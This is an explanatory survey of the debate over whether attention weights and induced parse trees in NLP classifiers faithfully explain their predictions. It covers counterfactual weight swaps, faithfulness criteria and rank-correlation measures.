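# Do attention weights and induced trees explain what a neural network does?

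## What attention weights and induced trees are, and what explaining a prediction requires

Attention weights and induced trees are intermediate results that some neural networks compute on the way from a text to a prediction. Attention weights are non-negative numbers, one for each word, that sum to 1 and set how much each word's vector counts in a weighted average inside the network. An induced tree is a grouping of a sentence's words into nested phrases, which a network learns without being shown correct trees. Researchers often shade the words of a sentence by their weights or draw the tree above it. In 2018 and 2019, researchers in natural language processing (the field that builds programs for handling text) began debating whether these pictures show the reason for a prediction. They disagree partly about experimental results and partly about what an explanation has to be.

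### How a classifier with attention works

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation. For each output word, the network computed a new set of weights over the source sentence. Researchers soon added attention to classifiers, which return one label for a whole text. Suppose a classifier reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes and tests the standard design, which processes a review of T words as follows.

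1. The network looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each word.
2. An encoder turns these into new vectors hₜ, one for each position t from 1 to T.
3. A scoring function gives each hₜ a single number eₜ. One common version is eₜ = v·tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q), where v, W₁ and W₂ hold learned numbers and Q is a query, such as an encoded question when the task is to answer questions about the text.
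4. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. The network forms the weighted average c = Σₜ αₜhₜ and reads the prediction from it: ŷ = σ(θ·c), where θ holds more learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into a probability.

Training adjusts the scoring function together with the rest of the network, using only the error in the final predictions. The training data doesn't label which words should receive weight.

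An attention weight alone gives neither the direction nor the size of a position's contribution to the input of σ. That input is Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ), so position t contributes αₜ(θ·hₜ). A position with weight 0.6 and θ·hₜ = 0.1 adds 0.06, while a position with weight 0.1 and θ·hₜ = −5 subtracts 0.5.

Step 2 causes more trouble because the weights fall on encoded vectors, which can carry information about other words. The usual encoder in the early experiments was a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. The vector at "good" in "not good at all" can therefore hold the negation. The network could even store its verdict on the whole review in the vector at the final full stop and put all its weight there. The heat map would then shade only the full stop, which would correctly record step 5 but not show which words mattered.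 Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing lay behind much of what they found, and for contrast they also trained a simple encoder that computes each hₜ from word t alone. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) also point out that each vector in a recurrent network summarises its surroundings, so a weight on one word falls partly on its neighbours.

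Before the dispute started, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) had already noted that recurrence in the encoded vectors makes interpretation harder. Its model, built to predict heart failure from the health records of some 264,000 patients, therefore uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights. The vector for each hospital or clinic visit is a linear function of the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded there. Each visit j has one weight αⱼ and a further set of weights βⱼ on the separate coordinates of its vector. This design gives the exact contribution of each recorded item to the output as a product of αⱼ, βⱼ, the item's own vector and the output layer. The paper warns that αⱼ alone shows which visit was influential but not why. The formula also holds the weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect that one visit has by changing the weights on the others.

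### What people claimed for the weights

The sentence that critics quote most often is from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which calls attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote it as a summary of the common view, but the full sentence limits the claim to tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the model lines up parts of the output with parts of the input. A translation model produces a set of weights for each output word, so a bilingual reader can check whether the weight for "chien" fell on "dog". A model that classifies a film review produces one set of weights and one label, so there is no such alignment to check.

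Other authors made the claim for classifiers without the limit. Choi and colleagues described RETAIN as clinically interpretable. Jain and Wallace list half a dozen more examples and add in a footnote that one of the two authors had earlier presented attention in the same way. A recent example is *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case. It reviews the dispute but still holds that attention scores over the sentences of a case give some useful explanation. As support, it examines how the predictions changed when the sentences with the highest scores were removed.

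### Networks that build a sentence along a tree

A tree-structured network starts with one vector per word and merges them into a single sentence vector. At each step, a learned merging function (a popular one is the Tree-LSTM) takes the vectors of two neighbouring words or phrases and returns one vector for the pair. The tree records which merges took place. For "the film was bad", the network might merge "the" with "film", then "was" with "bad", then the two results. After these three merges, a classifier predicts the label from the one remaining vector.

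Earlier systems took the tree from a parser trained on a treebank, a collection of sentences with trees drawn by linguists. Treebanks are expensive, and the linguists' tree may not be the best one for the task. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys the alternative, in which the network learns to build its own trees from the task alone. One such model scores every pair of neighbouring vectors, merges the best pair, and repeats until one vector remains. Researchers hoped that learned trees would improve predictions and, as Wu notes, interpretability.

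Networks have trouble learning which tree to choose. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each learned number would alter the error, and training adjusts the numbers to reduce it. But a tiny change in the scores almost never changes which tree scores highest, so the error stays the same, the gradient is zero, and the part that chooses the tree learns nothing. The network also cannot try every tree, because there are too many. Four words can be merged in 5 ways, ten words in 4,862, and twenty in about 1.8 billion.

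Wu describes several ways round this. A straight-through estimator picks the best tree when making the prediction, but computes the gradients as though that step had passed the scores along unchanged. These gradients are technically wrong but work reasonably well in practice. Relaxation replaces the single best tree with a weighted average over many possible trees, much as softmax attention averages over words, so the network no longer produces one tree that a person could inspect. Sampling draws trees at random in proportion to their scores, then raises the scores of trees that led to small errors. The gradient estimates are noisy because there are so many possible trees and no reward until the final label.

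An induced tree seems to have one advantage over a heat map, because it shows the order in which the network actually built its sentence vector. But that order may not affect the prediction. If the merging function were plain addition, then (a + b) + (c + d) and ((a + b) + c) + d would be the same vector, and every tree would yield the same prediction. Real merging functions are more complex than addition, but the training objective does not prevent the network from learning one that behaves much like it.

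### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. The explanation might cite earlier convictions when the forecast in fact depended on the defendant's address. If it is convincing, the judge acts on grounds that the model never used, whereas a clumsy explanation might have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case.

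An explanation can help people without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations, since a person able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed it. The tests should not use correct answers either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. They would also require testing for models whose designers call them interpretable by construction, and they give attention as an example.

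Some of the 2019 dispute stems from this distinction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account, whether or not it is faithful. They argue that, on that definition, attention can still offer "an explanation; not the explanation" even if other weights would have given the same prediction. This is a fair point, but a plausible account is a poor answer to why a model made a prediction, which is the question Jain and Wallace had said they were asking.

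Comparing an induced tree with a treebank shows whether the tree looks right to linguists. This is closer to testing plausibility than to testing faithfulness, because a network might rely heavily on groupings that no linguist would draw, or build textbook trees and not use them.

### Three assumptions, and the tests that rest on them

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it, so researchers use indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they described as the field's working assumptions without endorsing them.

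The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an experimenter can test an explanation method by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions. If the method then gives different explanations for the two models, it counts as unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments rest mainly on this assumption. Where the explanation can itself make predictions, as a short list of rules can, the experimenter can count how often it agrees with the model. The assumption is weak because two programs can produce the same output in different ways. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by quite different steps, for example, and correct descriptions of them should differ. Likewise, when a model and its copy get different explanations, both explanations may be right.

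The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Researchers test this on images by making small changes to the input. Text is harder to test because words cannot be changed by small amounts, and changing one word can change the meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's experiments under this assumption because Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of practically the same decision on the same text. A single failure is enough to refute a method, but passing any manageable number of these tests would not prove that it works.

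Every heat map depends on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The corresponding test is erasure, which checks whether the prediction changes when the words ranked highest by the explanation are deleted, or stays the same when the lowest-ranked words are deleted. In language, contributions are often not independent. The effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. In a review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either word may change nothing because the other is still there.

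### Faithfulness by degrees

A counterexample can refute any of the three assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg observed in 2020 that most of the literature consisted of such refutations. They thought this unproductive because an explanation that a person can read has to be simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for certain models and tasks, or for certain regions of the input. A heat map might then be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Later work has taken up the idea, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

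The argument shows that perfection is the wrong standard, but it does not provide a scale for faithfulness, and six years later there is still no agreed one. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

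Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a reason for the disagreement. Two common scores measure how much the model's confidence falls when words are deleted. Comprehensiveness is the fall after deleting the highlighted words, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else, and a small fall is good. Suppose the model is 98% sure that the review with "awful" and "dreadful" is negative, and the explanation highlights only "awful". Without that word the confidence might be 97%, a fall of 1 point, which is very poor for comprehensiveness. With that word alone it might be 96%, a fall of 2 points, which is very good for sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that criteria like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, both scores are reasonable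 but test different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words, while sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to support it. Requiring an explanation to be accurate does not settle which of the two a highlight is supposed to mean.

Consumer credit is a practical example. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and those reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. Official guidance allows the lender to find them by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Someone whose income is below the average for all applicants but typical of those who only just passed could be given "income" as a reason under the second comparison but not the first. Either notice would be accurate for the comparison it used.

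Jacovi and Goldberg had reached a related conclusion soon after their first paper, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They looked at models in which one component selects some words and a second predicts from those words alone. By the usual standard the selected words are a faithful explanation, since the second component received nothing else. But the first component could determine the label itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects. To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier to recover the model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without the words. For one such model, on news articles in four categories, the classifier scored 41.4%, where guessing would give 25%. The positions therefore carried information about the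 decision, though this does not prove that the model used it.

Researchers who use attention to explain a prediction should say which claim they are testing. It is true by construction that the vector at position t received weight αₜ, but the claim that word t was responsible for the prediction is much stronger and needs evidence. For trees, the corresponding claims are that the network merged certain words first and that the prediction depended on this grouping.

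### Four measures

An experimenter who replaces a model's attention weights with counterfactual ones needs two numbers: how far the prediction moved and how far the weights moved. Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter after them, use total variation distance for the prediction. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the total variation distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This distance doesn't measure whether the predicted label changed. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes at a distance of 0.02, but if it falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same at a distance of 0.39.

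For the weights, both pairs of authors use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each set of weights with the average of the two, m = (α + β)/2:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ/mₜ)

The divergence between two identical sets of weights is 0. If the two sets put weight on entirely different words, it is ln 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum for a text of any length. Moving most of the weight from the first of three words to the last, from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), gives 0.25. The formula ignores word order, so a shift to the next word counts as much as a shift to the far end of the text. With a recurrent encoder, where neighbouring vectors share information, a large divergence can overstate the real change.

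Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, such as rankings of words by attention weight and by importance score. An importance score estimates a word's effect on the prediction, using gradients or by deleting the word. τ is the fraction of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. If attention ranks the words of a phrase as "waste", "time", "of", "a" and the importance scores rank them "waste", "of", "time", "a", then five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words can lower τ. Suppose only one of ten words matters, and both rankings put it first but order the other nine at random. The 9 pairs that include that word agree and the other 36 cancel out on average, so τ averages 9/45, or 0.2.

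The usual measure for comparing trees is F1, which is based on the phrases they share. Precision is the share of the induced tree's phrases that also occur in the other tree, recall is the share of the other tree's phrases that occur in the induced one, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference tree for "the film was bad" contains "the film", "was bad" and the whole sentence. A trivial tree that always branches left contains "the film", "the film was" and the whole sentence. Two of the three phrases match, so F1 is 67. It drops to 50 if the whole sentence, which every tree contains, is left out. Scores are therefore comparable only when researchers count phrases in the same way, and a tree built without regard to the words may still score respectably. The highest possible score can also be below 100. A treebank may keep "the old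 film" as one flat phrase of three words, whereas a network that merges two items at a time has to add a phrase inside it. For "the old film was bad", at most three of such a network's four phrases can match, which gives full recall but an F1 of only 86. Researchers can also calculate F1 between the trees of separately trained copies of one model. The average over pairs of copies, called self-F1, shows how much the trees depend on chance differences in training.

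## Swapping a trained model's attention weights for different ones

If a heat map gives the reason for a prediction, a very different heat map should go with a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019 by changing only the attention weights of trained networks. In one example, a film review contained the words "what a waste of time". The original weights highlighted "waste", and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that highlighted "was", and the network's output was still 0.01. In their view, "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that singles out either word is misleading.

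Their argument rests on two properties they expected of faithful attention weights. The weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing them with different weights should change the prediction accordingly. They reported that neither property held consistently in their main network.

### The tasks and the two encoders

Jain and Wallace used twelve tasks. Seven are two-way classifications. Two of these separate positive from negative sentiment, one in single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and the other in whole reviews (IMDB). Three more separate tweets that mention a drug's side effects from those that don't, hockey from baseball posts in the 20 Newsgroups collection, and world from business news. The remaining two use hospital discharge summaries, one to recognise whether the patient has diabetes and the other to tell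 acute from chronic anaemia. Another four tasks are question answering, on CNN news articles and on three sets of short artificial stories called bAbI. In the last task, SNLI, the network reads two sentences and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a common kind of bidirectional recurrent network. The simple encoder, called "average", processed each word without mixing in information from the others. The name is a little confusing because this network also learned attention weights and took a weighted average. It classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM but was markedly worse at answering questions.

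### Why a swap may leave the prediction alone

Suppose a three-word text has attention weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the numbers θ·hₜ are 2, 2 and −1. The score is their weighted average, 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If we swap the first two weights, the heat map highlights the second word most instead of the first, but the score is still 1.7.

Now suppose the numbers are 3, 0 and −0.4. The same swap cuts the score from 2.06 to 0.56 and the probability from 0.89 to 0.64. The heat maps for the two cases look the same before the swap and the same after it. How much the swap changes the probability depends on the vectors that the weights multiply, which a heat map doesn't show.

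A recurrent encoder tends to produce the first case because it mixes information between words. In "good film", the vector at "film" may hold much the same evidence as the vector at "good". More generally, one can write each encoded vector as a part s that all positions share plus a part dₜ of its own. Because the weights sum to 1, the score is then

θ·s + Σₜ αₜ(θ·dₜ)

and the weights have no effect at all on the first term. If the encoder has put most of its evidence into s, almost any weights will do.

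Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the vectors are using conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. For ordinary LSTM encoders it averaged between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. Conicity alone doesn't prove that the output layer uses the shared direction. But when the researchers trained the network to produce less similar vectors, shuffling the weights changed the output much more, which supports the explanation.

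### Shuffling the weights

The simplest counterfactual weights are the original ones in a random order. For each test text, Jain and Wallace kept the encoded vectors, shuffled the weights 100 times, and measured the total variation distance between the new prediction and the original one after each shuffle. They reported the median of the 100 distances. In the toy example, the median change in probability across all six orders of the three weights is 0.04 with the first set of numbers and 0.28 with the second.

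For many texts, the BiLSTM gave one word a large attention weight, but shuffling the weights still changed the output little. For the review containing "waste", the median change in output was 0.006.

This may be partly due to how they measured the change. The function σ is nearly flat at high scores, so a fall in the score from 7 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.993. Wiegreffe and Pinter show an IMDB review for which the network gives a probability above 0.998 under three different sets of weights. On a text like that, changing the weights could change the score a good deal while the measured distance stayed small.

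Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the prediction falls when those words lose their weight. The effect was much smaller for patients without the disease, which is reasonable because discharge summaries don't record the absence of diabetes in any particular place.

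Wiegreffe and Pinter note another exception in the same results: shuffling also disturbed the answers to questions about CNN articles. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, investigated this difference between tasks by measuring how much accuracy a network lost after a shuffle. On single texts, the loss was 1.7 points for SST, 5.1 for IMDB and 7.8 for Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. On tasks with two texts, it was 41 points for SNLI, 55 for CNN and 67 or more for the bAbI stories. They concluded that attention can be interpreted on tasks with two texts, but that on single texts it is only a gate that lets more or less of each vector through.

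The drops are real, but they don't show that a network's largest weight marked the word that mattered. In these two-text networks, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first text, and the second text affects the output only through the weights. Shuffling the weights therefore cuts the network off from the second text, which would hurt accuracy whether or not the largest weight had marked the right word. SNLI accuracy fell from 75.7% to about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

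In another of their comparisons, giving every word of an IMDB review the same weight lowered accuracy by 6.3 points when they did it only after training, but by 0.8 points when the network also had equal weights during training. Much of the loss on this task therefore comes from a mismatch between the new weights and a network that had adapted to the old ones.

Researchers have since made similar interventions in models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer, before the softmax, rather than shuffling the weights. This raised the average weight on those words by 16 to 24%, a small shift in absolute terms (from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in one model). GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about a billion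 parameters behaved as before, OPT-1.3B got better at some distances and worse at others, and a larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, though on only two runs. All four models are small by current standards. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in weight only for words five positions back, not at the longer distances where they report no effect. The experiment is good evidence that extra attention to function words doesn't help these models, but weaker evidence about whether a model's own weights explain a given prediction.

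### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle might happen to miss the weights that would embarrass a heat map most, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. For each text they looked for k sets of weights α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + (1 / k(k − 1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

where α̂ is the original set. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights. The second rewards distance between the new sets, so that the search doesn't return the same answer k times. Each set had to keep the prediction within a total variation distance ε of the original, with ε = 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. In practice they replaced this hard limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it. They then reported the largest divergence among the sets that had stayed within ε.

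In the toy example with the numbers 2, 2 and −1, the weights 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give the original score of 1.7. They remove all the weight from the word that originally had the most, and their divergence from the original weights is 0.36. With the numbers 3, 0 and −0.4, no weights that keep the score within ε of the original have a divergence above about 0.10.

For many real texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69, which means that they lay on almost entirely different words. This was only slightly harder when the original weights were concentrated on one word. Diabetes was again the exception, with low divergences for patients whom the network judged to have the disease and high ones for the others.

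However, a divergence near the maximum doesn't always mean a different explanation. One bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the question-answering examples, the search had moved the weight to another occurrence of the correct word. By the formula, this is a complete change, but a person would get the same answer from either heat map.

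Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the attention part of the network might never produce the weights that the search finds. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this a main objection, and they also objected that an explanation need not be the only one. Jain and Wallace add that the search might find a second good explanation, such as "dreadful" in place of "awful" in a review that contains both. They would want a model to highlight both words, but they accept that others may be satisfied with a sufficient reason.

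The search supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. For many texts, the encoded vectors and the output layer can yield the network's prediction without the particular attention weights it computed. A heat map therefore can't by itself support the claim that the prediction would have changed if the weight had been elsewhere.

### Comparing attention with gradients and deleted words

The remaining test leaves the attention weights unchanged and compares how they rank words with how two importance scores rank them. The gradient score measures how fast the output changes as a word's input vector grows slightly. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing it, to measure the word's effect at the level of attention shown in the heat map. The deletion score, usually called leave-one-out, is the total variation distance between the predictions with and without the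 word. For the prediction without the word, the network recomputes everything, including the attention weights.

The table gives the average Kendall's τ between attention and each score. Where a cell has two numbers, they belong to the two classes.

| Task | Average words per text | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
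| IMDB | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, 0.69 means about 85%, and 0.1 means 55%. Random rankings would agree on 50% on average. In the hospital records, nearly every text had a statistically significant correlation, but this is due more to the length of the texts than to the strength of the correlations. With two thousand words, even a weak correlation is easy to distinguish from zero.

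The gap between the two encoders is the most striking result in the table, and some simple algebra accounts for much of it. With the weights fixed, a small change to word t in the averaging encoder alters only hₜ, so the score changes by αₜ(θ·Δhₜ). In the BiLSTM the same change can alter every vector, and the score changes by Σₛ αₛ(θ·Δhₛ), which may have little to do with αₜ. Deletion works similarly. Taking word t out of the averaging network, and letting the other weights grow to fill the gap, moves the weighted average by

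αₜ / (1 − αₜ) × (c − hₜ)

The attention weight is therefore a factor in both scores it is supposed to match. The averaging encoder is a useful check that the test can detect agreement, but much of that agreement is built into the scores.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the full gradient for a classifier with one transformer layer, letting the attention weights change along with a word's vector. For each attention head, the gradient has one part from the change in the vector and another from the change in the weights, and the word's attention weight αₜ multiplies both. They give this as a reason why gradients and attention partly agree. The gradient also depends on the output layer, which attention leaves out, so a word with a large attention weight can count against the predicted label. They warn that the relationship between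 gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of the low correlations may come from differences in how words that hardly matter are ranked. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that swapping the first two items of a long list lowers τ exactly as much as swapping the last two.

Jain and Wallace gave two replies to this objection. First, noise of this kind should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletion, but on average those two correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25. SNLI was the one exception in the comparison with deletion. Second, noise should also have lowered the correlation between attention and deletion for the averaging encoder, but that correlation was about 0.375 higher than for the BiLSTM.

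Neither reply quite settles the matter. The built-in agreement just described weakens the second. The earlier example of ten words, only one of which matters, shows a problem with the first. If gradients and deletion rank all ten words identically, while attention agrees on the top word and ranks the rest at random, τ is 1 between gradients and deletion but averages only 0.2 between attention and either of them. Gradients and deletion both measure effects on the output, so it wouldn't be surprising if they agreed about small effects as well as large ones. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement might be strong for only the top few words.

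Mohankumar and colleagues thought the bottom of the ranking made τ misleading, so they used Pearson's correlation instead. It takes account of the sizes of the numbers and therefore depends mostly on the largest ones. Between attention and gradients in an ordinary LSTM, it averaged 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where τ had been about 0.1. The networks were not identical to Jain and Wallace's, but the difference is too large to ignore. On single texts, attention and gradients agree far better about the words with large values than the low τ values would lead one to expect. However, the correlation was only 0.19 for deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing and 0.16 for the bAbI stories that require two facts, and noise at the bottom of the ranking is not a good explanation for these low values.

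The choice of measure can also make the agreement look better than it is. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) found that, in an image model, attention and importance had a τ of only about 0.05 for most test images, but a cosine similarity above 0.7. The second figure does not show strong agreement, because two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The paper concluded that the consistency was weak.

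A weighted τ, which counts swaps near the top of the ranking more heavily, seems a sensible compromise. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used one and found that it did not drop much for networks trained to move their attention away from the usual weights. This could mean that attention is robust, but it could equally mean that the measure doesn't distinguish between two rather different heat maps.

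When two rankings are compared only on their top k words, the result depends on k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six importance scores, not including attention, on sentence pairs averaging 21 words. Agreement tends to rise with k regardless of the scores, since any two rankings agree perfectly once k reaches the length of the text. They therefore chose k separately for each ranking, by counting the words whose score is above average and higher than that of both neighbours. For one of the weaker methods, gradient times input, this raised agreement by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of one, and by 0.02 compared with a fixed k of four. It brought no improvement over fixed values above five. The choice of k therefore explains some of the disagreement between scores, but most of it remains when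 k is chosen sensibly.

### When the importance scores disagree with one another

The correlation test uses gradient and deletion scores as a standard for attention. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard these scores as the truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. But they thought poor agreement with several such scores should worry anyone relying on attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who disputed most of the rest of the paper, found this part "convincing".

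In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether importance scores, the standard for judging attention, agree with one another. They compared five newer scores. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively, to approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They computed all five scores for a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and for DistilBERT, a small transformer, on 500 texts from each of five datasets.

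Leaving out pairs of methods that share most of their machinery, the average τ between importance scores was 0.27. Between attention and the scores it was 0.17. The averages conceal a large difference between the two networks:

| Network | Importance scores with one another | Attention with importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

For the transformer, Neely and colleagues combined the attention weights of all layers into one number per word. These numbers agreed with the scores slightly better than the scores agreed with each other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same quantity, yet their τ on DistilBERT was below 0.2 on every dataset. By the standard of the correlation test, at most one of the five methods could be any good for this model. Neely and colleagues chose to reject that standard, arguing that without a correct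 ranking to compare with, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

A longer follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows that heat maps can look much alike at a glance even when τ is low. For one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlight "technically", but the average τ between them is 0.01.

The scores can differ without either being wrong. In the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word. LIME's score is approximately the word's weighted contribution minus that of the placeholder that replaces it, so it depends on the choice of placeholder. The two formulas share a term but are otherwise quite different. More generally, *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between scores of the same kind to how they fill in missing inputs and how they divide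 up effects that several inputs have only in combination. Even without such combined effects, scores can conflict if the model's inputs depend on one another, as words nearly always do.

For models that write text, researchers must also choose what the score should explain, because each new word depends on both the user's prompt and the words the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method gives different maps depending on which of these influences the question is about. A score that credits the model's own earlier words may be correct without showing which part of the prompt led to the reply.

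A low correlation between attention and another score is enough to reject one reading of a heat map, that the words with the most weight are also the ones whose deletion or slight alteration would affect the prediction most. It doesn't show which ranking is the better explanation. A high correlation wouldn't show that attention is a good explanation either, since both rankings could miss the same thing.

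The case against attention is stronger where the other scores do agree with each other. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, Neely and colleagues found a τ of 0.65 between LIME and Integrated Gradients, which work in quite different ways, but only 0.20 and 0.22 between attention and the same two methods. Jain and Wallace mostly wrote about this sort of network and task. On SNLI, however, DeepLIFT agreed better with attention (0.32) than with LIME (0.17) or Integrated Gradients (0.25), even for the BiLSTM. The correlation test thus supports Jain and Wallace's warning for recurrent networks that classify single texts, but gives little reason to extend it to transformers.

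Instead of correlations, the 2022 paper by Neely and colleagues recommends trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the case at hand. That may well be practical advice for a content moderator, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful. They planned a more relevant test for later work, in which they would construct artificial data with a known correct ranking and see whether any of the methods recovered it.

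## Removing attended words or sentences until the decision changes

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights identify the words that mattered to the whole network. They may not, because a recurrent encoder can mix information from different words before it reaches the attention layer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the encoder aside and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer receives. They considered this the lowest standard that anyone might expect attention to meet.

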